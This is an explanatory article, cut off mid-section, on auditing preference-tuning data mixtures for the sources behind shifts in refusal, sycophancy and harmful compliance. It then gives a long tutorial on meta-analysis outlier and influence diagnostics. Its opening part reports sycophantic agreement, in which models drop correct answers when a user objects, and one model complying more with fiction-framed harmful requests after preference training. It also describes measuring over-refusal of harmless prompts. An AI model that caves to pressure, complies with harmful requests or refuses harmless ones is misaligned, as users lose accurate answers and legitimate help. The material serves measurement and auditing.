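# Auditing preference data mixtures for sources that dominate refusals, sycophancy and harmful compliance

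## What is a preference data mixture, and when does one source dominate it?

After a language model learns to predict text, its developers adjust its behaviour in further rounds of training. One of these, preference tuning, uses comparisons between a better and a worse response to the same prompt. Developers usually combine sets of comparisons from different sources into a mixture, often a few hundred thousand comparisons in all, and train on the whole. They usually want a more helpful model, but the same training can change how often the model refuses a request, how easily it gives in to a user who wrongly objects, and whether it helps with something dangerous. Auditing a mixture means finding out which part of it caused such a change.

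### From preference pairs to a trained model

The unit of the data is the preference pair: a prompt $x$ with two responses, the chosen one $y_c$ and the rejected one $y_r$. A pair records which response won, and usually not by how much. Most training methods therefore borrow a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each response a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$ at

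$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

The older way of using this formula has two steps. Developers train a reward model, a network that outputs $r$, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$ over all pairs. They then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses with high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. For the penalised problem, the best possible model $\pi^*$ satisfies $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the two rewards in a pair, so the language model's own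 probabilities can stand in for the reward. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, write the resulting loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log\sigma(\beta\, m_\theta)\big], \qquad m_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}.$$

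Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the result of supervised fine-tuning (SFT, training on example responses). The number $\beta>0$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. The margin $m_\theta$ measures how much training has shifted the model towards the chosen response over the rejected one. A common variant divides each logarithm by its response's length in tokens to reduce the bias towards long answers.

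The number of pairs is a poor guide to their effect because the loss does not weight them equally during training. Its gradient gives each pair a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$, which starts at $\beta/2$ and is below $0.05\beta$ once $\beta m_\theta$ reaches 3. Pairs that the model quickly learns to order correctly therefore soon have little effect on the update, while pairs that it keeps ordering the other way have a weight above $\beta/2$.

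### What open mixtures contain

Most commercial developers do not publish their preference data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, does, and two of its mixtures recur in research. The mixture for the 8-billion-parameter model in *Tulu 3* (2024) has 271,409 pairs in seven parts. About 43% of the pairs reuse prompts from the SFT stage. Another 24% come from instructions with added constraints, 15% from a cleaned version of the public dataset UltraFeedback, 10% from WildChat (real user conversations), and 7% from Persona IF, a synthetic set for precise instruction following. For most of these, Ai2's researchers sampled four models from a pool for each prompt and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5 on four aspects. They used the response with the highest average as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from those that scored lower. None of the seven parts is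 labelled as safety data, although the SFT data behind the reused prompts includes safety sets.

*Olmo 3* (2025) documents the successor mixture, Dolci Instruct DPO, which has 259,922 prompts from more than twenty datasets. Three of these are explicitly about safety (CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak) and together supply 26,671 prompts, or 10%. Chat and instruction-following sets supply 28%, coding 16%, science 13% and mathematics 10%.

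Djuhera and colleagues compared five open DPO datasets under identical training settings. The task shares below come from labels that a language model assigned.

| Dataset | Size | What decided the ranking | Information seeking | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | GPT-4o ratings | 38% | 17% | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | over 60,000 prompts | GPT-4 ratings | 49% | 4% | 13% |
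| Code-Preference-Pairs | over 55,000 pairs | bugs inserted on purpose | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| ORPO | 44,218 pairs | a mix of earlier datasets | 38% | 29% | 9% |
| HelpSteer | 10,681 prompts | human ratings | 51% | 3% | 5% |

These five datasets overlap. TuluDPO contains much of UltraFeedback, and ORPO is itself a mixture, so an auditor who removed only the dataset labeled UltraFeedback from a combination of the five would leave many of its prompts in place.

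The study also checked the labels with a separate reward model, which scored the rejected response higher in 20–30% of pairs in every dataset except the coding one. This disagreement doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, because the reward model also makes mistakes. Its training data included UltraFeedback, so it is less independent than the paper suggests. A second reward model gave similar results on the two datasets where the researchers tried it.

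The study is less useful for refusals and harmful compliance. An automatic classifier rated 95–98% of samples in each dataset as safe, but even 2% of TuluDPO is more than 5,000 pairs. The researchers left safety out of their filtering recipe because it did not correlate with performance, which they measured on fourteen benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, instruction following and code. None of these tests whether a model refuses what it should.

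### What counts as a source

A source is a part of the data with a common origin, which can be defined in at least four ways. The origin can be the dataset the prompts came from, the people or models that judged the responses, the models that wrote the responses, or the method of making pairs. Auditors can attribute a behavior only to the units into which they have divided the data, so they need to choose a definition before computing any statistics.

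The choice of judge seems to matter least, at least when all the judges are capable language models. *Tulu 3* reports a test in which five models ranked the same responses to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The models tuned on these rankings had average scores between 56.6 and 57.3, and safety scores between 61.6 and 62.8. Human annotators may well differ from each other more than these five judges did.

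The models that write the responses are another matter. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, set two recipes side by side. One samples a pool of 22 strong models and lets GPT-4o pick the winner. The other, delta learning, uses just two models and always treats the larger one's response as chosen, with no judge at all. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out what a fixed pair of generators does to the data. Take any surface feature $f$, such as bullet points, and let $p_f$ be the share of a model's responses that have it. Someone who sees only that feature can then guess which response is the chosen one with accuracy

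$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|p_f(\text{chosen model}) - p_f(\text{rejected model})\big|.$$

Suppose the larger model's response is always labeled as preferred, and the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses while the smaller one uses them in 30%. A rule that picks the response with bullet points, and guesses when both or neither have them, is then right 75% of the time, whatever the quality of the answers. Adding more pairs from the same two models does not help, because the new pairs have the same bias. Drawing from many models weakens the bias, since the model that favors bullet points is then sometimes preferred and sometimes rejected. It does not remove a bias that good models share, such as writing longer answers.

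Changing the responses can change the results of training even when the prompts stay the same. A small Olmo model gained 4.8 points on average over four benchmarks when trained on the original responses, which came from many models and were ranked by a judge. It lost 0.1 points when the responses came from fixed pairs of models instead. An audit by prompt dataset would not distinguish these two mixtures.

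Dolci combines both recipes. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) count 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 judged pairs and 10,000 multi-turn pairs in the mixture. The two large groups draw on a common pool of prompts, so each prompt dataset supplies pairs to both. An auditor who removes the prompt datasets one at a time removes pairs from both groups each time, and could easily conclude that no source stands out even if one recipe causes the whole effect.

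### The three behaviours and how to measure them

Harmful compliance is carrying out a request that the model should refuse. To measure it, testers send the model a fixed list of such requests, and a person or a classifier marks each response as compliance or refusal. The harmful-response rate is the share marked as compliance. Over-refusal is the opposite error, refusing a harmless request. The standard test for it, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. An audit needs both rates because a model that refuses everything would have a harmful-response rate of zero but be useless.

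Results also depend on the choice of test requests. *Olmo 3* reports nearly the same safety score for its 7-billion-parameter Instruct model before DPO (89.5) and after it (89.9). But the interpretability company Goodfire, whose work Ai2 (2026) describes, found that Olmo was more likely to comply with harmful requests after preference training, for instance when the requests were framed as fiction.

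Sycophancy includes flattery and sycophantic agreement, which is giving up a correct answer because the user objects. Sycophantic agreement is easier to count. Blank and colleagues take 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all their models answer correctly and follow each answer with one of eleven objections, such as "That's wrong!" They report the percentage of answers that change from correct to wrong, averaged over the objections.

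Some answers would flip without any pressure. Huang and Cai (2026) control for this in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* by writing the model's first verdict themselves, then subtracting the flip rate after a neutral remark from the flip rate after an objection. The correction can be large. At the end of its first pretraining stage, one Olmo 3 model abandoned the planted verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark. They also found that sycophancy was present before post-training began in most of the 30 model lineages they followed. A high rate in the finished model is therefore weak evidence that the preference data caused it, and an audit needs to explain the change from the SFT checkpoint instead.

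### Share, anomaly and influence

A source can have a large share of the pairs, an unusual effect when a model is trained on it alone, or a large influence on the finished model. These are three different properties, so the largest or strangest source is not necessarily the most influential. To illustrate with an invented mixture, suppose, unrealistically, that the mixture's effect on the harmful-response rate is the average of the effects its sources would have alone, weighted by size, and that an ordinary source alone would raise the rate by 4 points.

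| Source | Share of pairs | Effect alone | Change in the result if ordinary pairs replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | +4 points | 0 |
| B | 20% | +14 points | −2.0 points |
| C | 1% | +44 points | −0.4 points |
| All others | 19% | +4 points | 0 |

The full mixture raises the rate by 6.4 points. B has the most influence, although A is the largest source and C is the most unusual. The last column also depends on the design. If the auditor deletes A without replacing it, B and C make up more of the remaining mixture, and the effect rises from 6.4 to 10 points. A source effect is therefore always the effect of a stated change, whether removal, replacement or addition.

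Real mixtures offer similar cases. Ai2's researchers expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining responses to the same prompts, and average performance hardly changed. Persona IF, at 7% of the Tulu 3 mixture, clearly raised the score for precise instruction following but slightly lowered the overall average, so influence has to be defined for a named behaviour. Code-Preference-Pairs is an example of an anomalous source. Training a Llama model on it alone raised one coding score from 58 to 71 and cut a science reasoning score from 55 to 45, though a Qwen model got the coding gain without the loss. Yet when Djuhera and colleagues included a filtered selection of those pairs in their own mixture, at 7% of the total, the Llama model's science reasoning score rose from 55 to 59. Nobody retrained without the coding pairs, so their exact influence on that score is unknown,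 but they did not dominate it.

The effects of real sources also do not average as neatly as those of the invented ones. In the *Tulu 3* trials, adding pairs built on WildChat prompts that the SFT stage had not used raised average performance by 0.2 points in one mixture. It lowered performance by 0.7 points in another mixture that also contained reused WildChat prompts and regenerated UltraFeedback pairs. Differences this small may be noise, but *Olmo 3* similarly reports that a larger share of coding prompts made coding scores worse. A source's effect on its own is only a hint of its effect in a mixture. So it seems best to reserve "dominate" for influence. A source dominates a behaviour if changing that source, with the rest held fixed, moves the behaviour far more than the same change to any other source would.

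Statisticians have dealt with a similar problem for decades in meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies of one question. If ten trials of a drug each report an effect with a margin of error, the meta-analyst combines them in a weighted average that gives more weight to the more precise trials, and checks whether they disagree by more than chance would explain. Meta-analysts have separate diagnostics for whether one trial carries much of the weight, reports a result out of line with the rest, or shifts the pooled answer when left out. An auditor could treat each source as a study and its source effect as the study's result. No published work appears to have done this for a preference mixture, so this is only a proposal. The most obvious difficulty is that the sources in a mixture all act on the same model at once, whereas drug trials run independently of one another.

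## How do meta-analysts find a study that drives or does not fit the result?

Meta-analysts judge each study against a model of how much study results ordinarily differ. A much-used example dataset consists of 13 trials of the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis, published between 1948 and 1980. Viechtbauer (2010) tabulates them in *Conducting Meta-Analyses in R with the metafor Package*. His metafor package, which is free and written for the statistical language R, computes most of the quantities below. Each trial gives a relative risk, which is the risk of tuberculosis in vaccinated people divided by the risk in unvaccinated people. The analysis uses the logarithm of this ratio so that halving and doubling the risk count as equally large effects. A log relative risk of 0 means the vaccine had no effect, and −0.69 means it halved the risk.

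### The random-effects model

Let $y_i$ be the effect that study $i$ observed and $\theta_i$ its true effect, the one it would have found with endless participants. The random-effects model has two layers:

$$y_i = \theta_i + e_i,\quad e_i \sim N(0, v_i), \qquad\qquad \theta_i = \mu + u_i,\quad u_i \sim N(0, \tau^2).$$

The sampling variance $v_i$ measures how much $y_i$ would vary if someone repeated the trial with new participants. Analysts compute it from the trial's own data and treat it as known. Here it depends mostly on the number of tuberculosis cases. Trial 8, in Madras, had 1,004 cases and a sampling variance of 0.004. Trial 12 had 4,839 participants but only eight cases, and its sampling variance was 0.53.

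The other variance, $\tau^2$, is the heterogeneity: how much the true effects differ between studies. The vaccine may work better in some places than in others, and larger trials would not make that difference go away. Once the analyst has an estimate $\hat\tau^2$, each study gets a weight equal to the inverse of its total variance, and the pooled mean is the weighted average:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{v_i + \hat\tau^2}, \qquad \hat\mu = \frac{\sum w_i y_i}{\sum w_i}, \qquad \text{SE}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum w_i}}.$$

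For the BCG trials, $\hat\tau^2$ is 0.313 and $\hat\mu$ is −0.71, which is a relative risk of 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.70), so the vaccine cuts the risk by about half on average. But the model implies that 95% of true relative risks lie between about 0.15 and 1.55, so in some places the vaccine may do nothing. Heterogeneity also makes the weights more equal. Madras carries 10% of the total weight, compared with 41% if $\tau^2$ were zero, and even the tiny trial 12 carries 4%.

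Two statistics summarize the disagreement. Cochran's $Q$ adds up the squared distances from a pooled mean $\bar y$ that uses the weights $1/v_i$:

$$Q = \sum \frac{(y_i - \bar y)^2}{v_i}.$$

If all $k$ studies had the same true effect, $Q$ would be around $k-1$, which is 12 here, but it is 152. The excess over $k-1$, suitably scaled, gives a simple estimate of $\tau^2$. For these trials it is 0.309, close to the 0.313 from restricted maximum likelihood, metafor's default method. $I^2$ is the share of the total variability that comes from heterogeneity, $\hat\tau^2/(\hat\tau^2 + \tilde v)$, where $\tilde v$ is a typical sampling variance. Here $\tilde v = 0.026$, so $I^2$ is 92%. The same spread of true effects produces a higher $I^2$ when the trials are larger, because their sampling variance is smaller.

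These estimates are imprecise because there are only 13 trials, and the 95% interval for $\tau^2$ runs from 0.12 to 1.11. $Q$ and $I^2$ also do not show which trials are responsible for the heterogeneity.

### Residuals and leverage

*Outlier and influence diagnostics for meta-analysis* (Viechtbauer and Cheung, 2010) adapts a family of diagnostics from ordinary regression to find studies that drive the result or do not fit it. Most of them compare the results of fitting the model with and without one study. The subscript $(i)$ below marks an estimate from the data without study $i$.

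The studentized deleted residual measures whether study $i$ is further from the others than sampling error and ordinary heterogeneity would explain:

$$t_i = \frac{y_i - \hat\mu_{(i)}}{\sqrt{v_i + \hat\tau^2_{(i)} + \text{SE}(\hat\mu_{(i)})^2}}.$$

Analysts leave the study out because an extreme study pulls the mean towards itself and inflates $\hat\tau^2$, and both effects would make it look less extreme. Trial 4, for example, found a log relative risk of −1.44, while the other twelve trials average −0.63. The difference is −0.81 with a standard error of 0.56, so $t_4$ is about −1.4. Trial 12 differs more from the other trials, by 1.2 in total, but its estimate is so imprecise that its $t$ is only 1.3. For a study that fits the model, $t_i$ roughly follows a standard normal distribution and falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. Analysts usually call a study outside that range an outlier.

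The hat value $h_i$ measures a study's leverage, which is how far the study could move the result, whatever it found. In a model with only a mean, $h_i$ is the study's share of the total weight, $w_i/\sum w_j$.

A study needs both leverage and a residual to have influence, and the reason is simple arithmetic. The pooled mean is itself a weighted average of study $i$ and the mean of all the others:

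$$\hat\mu = h_i\, y_i + (1-h_i)\,\hat\mu_{(i)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \hat\mu - \hat\mu_{(i)} = h_i\,\big(y_i - \hat\mu_{(i)}\big).$$

Deleting a study shifts the pooled estimate noticeably only if the study has enough weight and disagrees with the rest, so even a study with 90% of the weight changes nothing if it agrees with them. The equation is exact if the deletion leaves the other studies' weights in the same proportions, but those proportions change slightly when $\hat\tau^2$ changes. For trial 4, the predicted shift is −0.079 and the actual shift is −0.085.

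### What changes when a study is left out

The remaining diagnostics measure the change in different units.

**DFFITS** answers how many standard errors the predicted effect for study $i$ moves when the study leaves the analysis. An early version of metafor's *influence.rma.uni* help page defines it as

$$\text{DFFITS}_i = \frac{\hat y_i - \hat y_{i(i)}}{\text{SE}(\hat y_{i(i)})},$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the model's prediction for study $i$. Later versions scale the shift slightly differently. In a model with only a mean, the prediction is $\hat\mu$ for every study.

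**Cook's distance** is about the fitted result as a whole. Write $\hat\beta$ for the list of all estimated coefficients and $\hat\Sigma$ for their covariance matrix. Then

$$D_i = (\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{(i)})^{\top}\, \hat\Sigma^{-1}\, (\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{(i)}).$$

When the model estimates only a mean, this is the squared shift in $\hat\mu$ divided by its squared standard error. If $\tau^2$ stays fixed, it also equals $t_i^2\, h_i/(1-h_i)$, which again multiplies a residual term by a leverage term.

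**DFBETAS** measures how much each coefficient shifts when a study is removed, divided by that coefficient's standard error. It therefore identifies which conclusion depends on the study. It becomes useful when the model contains moderators, which are study characteristics such as location that may explain why results differ.

**The covariance ratio** is the determinant of the coefficients' covariance matrix without study $i$, divided by the same determinant with all studies. A value below 1 means that the estimates are more precise without the study. *influence.ME*, a paper on a related R package, describes two typical cases: high leverage with a small residual is associated with standard errors that are too small, and low leverage with a large residual is associated with standard errors that are too large.

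**$\hat\tau^2$ and $Q$ after deletion** show how much of the disagreement between studies comes from the deleted one. Removing Madras lowers $Q$ from 152 to 68, but $\hat\tau^2$ only from 0.313 to 0.273, because $Q$ divides by the sampling variance alone and so reacts strongly to a moderate deviation in a very precise trial.

"Residual times leverage" misses the influence a study can have through the estimated heterogeneity, which affects how much weight the other studies get. In *possible miscalculation of Cook's distances*, Norouzian, Viechtbauer and Dolgorukova discuss six experiments from three studies. The first study contributed effects of 68 and 18, and the other four experiments ranged from 10 to 31. The 68 had the outlying residual, but the ordinary 18 had the large Cook's distance. Dolgorukova suspected a bug, but Viechtbauer checked the calculation by hand and found it correct.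 Deleting the 18 changed the estimated heterogeneity, which gave the 68 more weight and moved the pooled mean towards it. When the software held the variances fixed, the 68 was the influential one. With few studies, a large Cook's distance can therefore flag a harmless study because removing it gives an outlier more weight.

### The Baujat plot

The Baujat plot, introduced in a 2002 reanalysis of 65 trials, shows each study as a point, with its contribution to heterogeneity ($Q$) on the horizontal axis and its influence on the pooled mean on the vertical axis. Influence is the squared change in the mean when the study is removed, divided by the variance of the mean without it. The original version assumes $\tau^2 = 0$, so the vertical value equals the horizontal value times $h_i/(1-h_i)$, and among studies that contribute equally to $Q$, those with more weight are higher on the plot.

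Four of the BCG trials show the difference. With all 13 trials and $\tau^2$ set to zero, the pooled relative risk is 0.65.

| Trial | Share of weight | Contribution to $Q$ (horizontal) | Influence (vertical) | Relative risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (Hart and Sutherland) | 8% | 51.1 | 4.6 | 0.71 |
| 6 (Stein and Aronson) | 24% | 18.3 | 5.7 | 0.73 |
| 8 (Madras) | 41% | 49.4 | 34.9 | 0.48 |
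| 10 (Rosenthal, 1961) | 2% | 12.1 | 0.3 | 0.66 |

Trials 4 and 8 (Madras) contribute almost equally to $Q$ and together account for two thirds of it, but trial 8 moves the mean much more. Trial 6 contributes far less to $Q$ than trial 4 but is slightly more influential, because it has three times trial 4's weight.

Metafor can also draw the plot for random-effects models, with squared standardized residuals on the horizontal axis. The plot then looks quite different, because heterogeneity makes the weights more equal. Deleting Madras from the random-effects analysis moves the relative risk only from 0.49 to 0.45.

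### Outliers and influential trials in the BCG data

In the random-effects model without moderators, no BCG trial stands out. The largest studentized deleted residual is about 1.4 in absolute value. The largest Cook's distance, for trial 4, is about 0.22, half of metafor's cut-off for that model. Deleting any one trial leaves the pooled relative risk between 0.45 and 0.53. No trial stands out despite an $I^2$ of 92% because $\hat\tau^2$ already includes the disagreement between trials. With so much expected spread, even a relative risk of 0.20 or 1.56 is not unusual.

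Moderators change this. The vaccine might work less well near the equator, where harmless environmental bacteria may already give people some protection, and it might have changed over the years. Viechtbauer therefore lets the expected effect depend on a trial's distance from the equator, in degrees of latitude, and its year of publication:

$$\theta_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{latitude}_i + \beta_2\,\text{year}_i + u_i.$$

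The remaining heterogeneity, $\hat\tau^2$, falls from 0.313 to 0.111. In the formulas above, the prediction for a trial with that latitude and year replaces the pooled mean. The hat value becomes how much this prediction changes when the trial's own result changes by 1.

The help page *influence.rma.uni.Rd* prints the diagnostics for all 13 trials. The table shows the six most interesting, and the other seven all have residuals smaller than 1 and Cook's distances below 0.15. For DFBETAS, the table gives the largest of the three coefficients' values, ignoring sign.

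| Trial | Residual $t_i$ | Hat value | DFFITS | Cook's distance | DFBETAS | Covariance ratio | $\hat\tau^2$ without it | $Q$ without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.40 | **0.81** | **−2.94** | **7.32** | **2.54** | 3.52 | 0.091 | 23.2 |
| 6 | 1.06 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 1.36 | 0.099 | 21.3 |
| 7 | **−2.60** | 0.08 | −0.68 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.054 | 19.1 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 3.00 | 0.150 | 24.1 |
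| 12 | 1.47 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.106 | 26.1 |
| 13 | **2.13** | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.050 | 21.5 |
| Cut-off | 1.96 | 0.69 | 1.64 | 2.37 | 1 | none | none | none |
| All trials | | | | | | | 0.111 | 28.3 |

Bold values exceed the cut-off. For $p$ coefficients and $k$ studies, metafor marks a study as influential if its hat value is above $3p/k$, the absolute value of its DFFITS is above $3\sqrt{p/(k-p)}$, its Cook's distance is above the median of a chi-square distribution with $p$ degrees of freedom, or any of its DFBETAS is above 1. The rule does not use the residual.

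Trials 7 and 13 are outliers but not influential. Trial 7 found a relative risk of 0.20 at 19 degrees of latitude, where the model fitted to the other trials predicts 0.81. Trial 13 found no benefit (0.98), where the prediction was 0.44. Removing either one halves the remaining heterogeneity and makes the coefficients more precise, but changes their values only slightly. Trial 12's result is also far from its prediction, which is not surprising because the trial had only eight tuberculosis cases.

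Trial 4 is influential, though not an outlier, because it provides nearly the only evidence for separating the effect of latitude from that of time. It came out in 1977 and took place at 52 degrees. The other five trials above 40 degrees all came out between 1948 and 1961, and the other trials after 1961 all took place at 33 degrees or below.

Trial 4 has a DFBETAS of −2.54 for latitude, which means that the latitude estimate changes a lot when the trial is removed. In the full analysis, each degree of latitude lowers the log relative risk by 0.028, with a standard error of 0.010, and the year makes no visible difference. Refitting the model without trial 4 shrinks the latitude effect to about 0.004 and doubles its standard error to 0.020. The conclusion that latitude matters and the year does not therefore depends on a single trial, which one would not discover from its unremarkable residual.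 A study's influence also depends on the model. If one drops the year from the model instead of dropping the trial, trial 4's hat value falls to 0.35 and its Cook's distance to 0.25, both well below the cut-offs.

None of the 13 trials is both an outlier and influential, but a study can be both. Metafor's *Plot of Influence Diagnostics* shows a meta-analysis of correlations with three outliers, two of which also strongly influence the result.

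### How much the cut-offs matter

On the same help page, Viechtbauer calls the cut-offs "(somewhat) arbitrary" and asks analysts to apply knowledge of the subject as well. The ±1.96 cut-off doesn't account for the number of studies. Viechtbauer (2021), in *Open Online R Stream*, includes code to calculate how often chance alone produces large residuals. With 20 studies, there is a 64% chance that at least one residual falls outside ±1.96. With 13 studies, the number of BCG trials, the same calculation gives 49% for at least one and 14% for two or more. The two outliers among the BCG trials are therefore only weak evidence that anything is wrong with either trial.

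The review *Strengthening women's empowerment and gender equality in fragile contexts* corrects for this with a Bonferroni cut-off, which rises with the number of studies. For 13 studies it would be 2.89, and neither trial 7 nor trial 13 would be an outlier. *Group Psychosocial Interventions Following Acquired Brain Injury* is stricter about influence, using a DFBETAS limit of $2/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of effects, together with a rule for Cook's distance. For the BCG trials that limit is 0.55, and on its own it would add trials 6 and 13 to the influential ones. Trial 13 can therefore be an outlier, influential, both or neither, depending on the published convention used. Trial 4 is influential under all of them, by a wide margin. It seems sensible to look for wide margins like this and to read little into a study falling just past a cut-off. Bootstrap simulation can also replace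 the fixed cut-offs.

A flagged study also may not matter for the question at hand. The brain injury review flagged eight studies as influential, but removing them changed neither the overall result nor the moderator results. In *Screening positive rate and radiographically confirmed prevalence of scoliosis in Chinese children*, a meta-regression of 84 studies, five had residuals beyond 1.96, about as many as expected by chance, and none exceeded the limits for Cook's distance or DFBETAS.

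Practice on removing flagged studies varies. *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence* considered excluding only studies that were both outliers and influential, to avoid losing informative cases. That rule would keep all 13 BCG trials, including the one on which the latitude finding depends. Metafor's documentation recommends examining flagged studies in detail before removing any, because an unusual result can reveal an unexpected moderator. An unflagged study may still be an outlier, because these diagnostics all delete one study at a time and two similar outliers can mask each other.

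## What if several studies distort the result together, or a study is fabricated?

Deleting one study at a time works poorly when several studies are wrong in the same way. Suppose four studies find an effect of 0.1, four find −0.1, and several faulty studies all find 1, each with a standard error of 0.1. The table shows the result of leaving out one faulty study and comparing it with the rest.

| Faulty studies in the data | Mean of the remaining studies | $\hat\tau^2$ of the remaining studies | Residual of the deleted study |
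|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.111 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.177 | 1.8 |

A single faulty study is obvious, but when there are three, none reaches the usual cut-off of 1.96. When one is left out, the other two still pull the mean towards themselves and, more importantly, increase the estimated spread of results. Statisticians call this masking. Deleting one of the three moves the pooled mean only from 0.27 to 0.20, although deleting all three would move it to 0.

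The converse is swamping, where an outlier makes ordinary studies look unusual. If an analyst combines the same eight ordinary studies with one faulty study that has a tenth of their sampling variance, and assumes that all nine share one true effect, the faulty study gets more than half of the weight. Its residual is 21, but the eight ordinary studies also get residuals between −4.7 and −6.7, so the analyst would flag all nine. A random-effects model is less prone to swamping because it allows for more spread, but this also makes it prone to masking.

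Both problems have long been known in regression. *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2016) reports simulations in which a leave-one-out measure missed many of the influential points in one setting and flagged almost all of the harmless ones in another.

An analyst could delete groups of studies instead, but would have to guess the size of the group. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) explains that a group that is too small leaves outliers that mask the others, while one that is too large includes ordinary data. The analyst could also delete the worst study, refit the model and repeat. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) traces this stepwise approach to a 1980 textbook by Belsley and colleagues. It can work if the analyst ranks studies by influence, since each of the three faulty studies moves the mean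 more than any ordinary one does. But if the procedure deletes only studies with residuals beyond 1.96, it stops without removing any.

### Fitting the model to every subset

A GOSH plot (graphical display of study heterogeneity) lets the analyst look for studies that distort the result together without first guessing which ones they are. The analyst fits the model to every possible subset of the studies and plots each subset's pooled effect against its heterogeneity, measured for instance by $I^2$. If the studies agree, the points form a single, roughly symmetric cloud. Separate clouds suggest outliers or subgroups.

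The invented example with three faulty studies has 2,047 subsets. Every subset that mixes faulty and ordinary studies has an $I^2$ above 90%, while no subset from only one group exceeds 50%. The plot therefore shows the cluster that deleting one study at a time missed. It doesn't show which studies cause the split, so the analyst has to colour the subsets that contain a suspect study and see whether they separate from the rest.

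Metafor's documentation plots subsets of 16 trials of intravenous magnesium after a heart attack. The smaller trials suggested that magnesium prevents deaths, but ISIS-4, a trial with 58,050 patients, found no benefit. Subsets that include ISIS-4 are red and the others are blue. The original GOSH method assumes one true effect, so ISIS-4 dominates almost any subset that contains it, and a split between the colours reflects its size as well as its disagreement with the other trials.

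A set of $k$ studies has $2^k-1$ non-empty subsets, so each additional study roughly doubles the number. Metafor's *GOSH Plots for 'rma' Objects* gives 1,023 subsets for 10 studies and 1,048,575 for 20. When there are more than a million subsets, the software draws a million at random by default. This sample usually still shows a large cluster, but each random subset contains about half of the studies, so if there are many outliers, few subsets will exclude them all.

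### Starting from a consistent core

The forward search builds up from studies that agree. *Detecting outlying studies in meta-regression models using a forward search algorithm* (2016) brought it to meta-analysis, and Petropoulou, Salanti and colleagues (2021), in *A forward search algorithm for detecting extreme study effects in network meta-analysis*, extended it to analyses that compare several treatments at once. Their version works like this:

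1. Draw 100 random subsets, each with about a fifth of the studies, and fit the model to each one.
2. For each fit, calculate the residuals of all studies, including those outside the subset. The subset with the smallest median absolute residual becomes the core. The median tolerates some wild values, so a good core can ignore the outliers.
3. Add the remaining study that is closest to the fitted model, and refit.
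4. Repeat until every study is in, and look for sudden jumps in the pooled effect, $\hat\tau^2$ or Cook's distance along the way.

In the invented example, the eight ordinary studies enter first. The first faulty study then enters with a residual of about 9, and $\hat\tau^2$ jumps from 0.001 to 0.111. The other two faulty studies have not entered yet, so they cannot mask it.

Petropoulou and colleagues applied the method to 24 trials of counselling for people who want to stop smoking. Trial 3 entered last, raising $\hat\tau^2$ from 0.15 to 0.59 and the odds ratio for quitting with individual counselling, compared with no contact, from 1.59 to 2.07. They then repeated the search from 100 random starting subsets without first checking how well those fitted. Trial 3 entered last 82 times, entered partway through three times, and was in the starting subset 15 times. When the starting subset contains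 an outlier, heterogeneity starts high and then falls as ordinary studies join.

In a second dataset, 35 trials of treatments for a skin condition, backward deletion removed four trials but kept trial 28. In the forward search, trial 28 entered last, and a statistic for the conflict between direct and indirect comparisons rose from 3.7 to 23.1. This doesn't establish that forward searches are better, because the backward method looked only at residuals while the forward search also monitored the conflict. Petropoulou and colleagues concede that other deletion diagnostics might have found the trial. Their most serious concern about the forward search is that one can't tell from the plot alone whether a jump is due to chance.

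### Giving a suspect study more variance

Instead of removing a suspect study, an analyst can let the model treat it as less reliable. Gumedze and Jackson (2011), in *A random effects variance shift model for detecting and accommodating outliers*, add a third variance, $\omega_j^2$, for a suspect study $j$. Its weight then becomes

$$w_j = \frac{1}{v_j + \hat\tau^2 + \hat\omega_j^2}.$$

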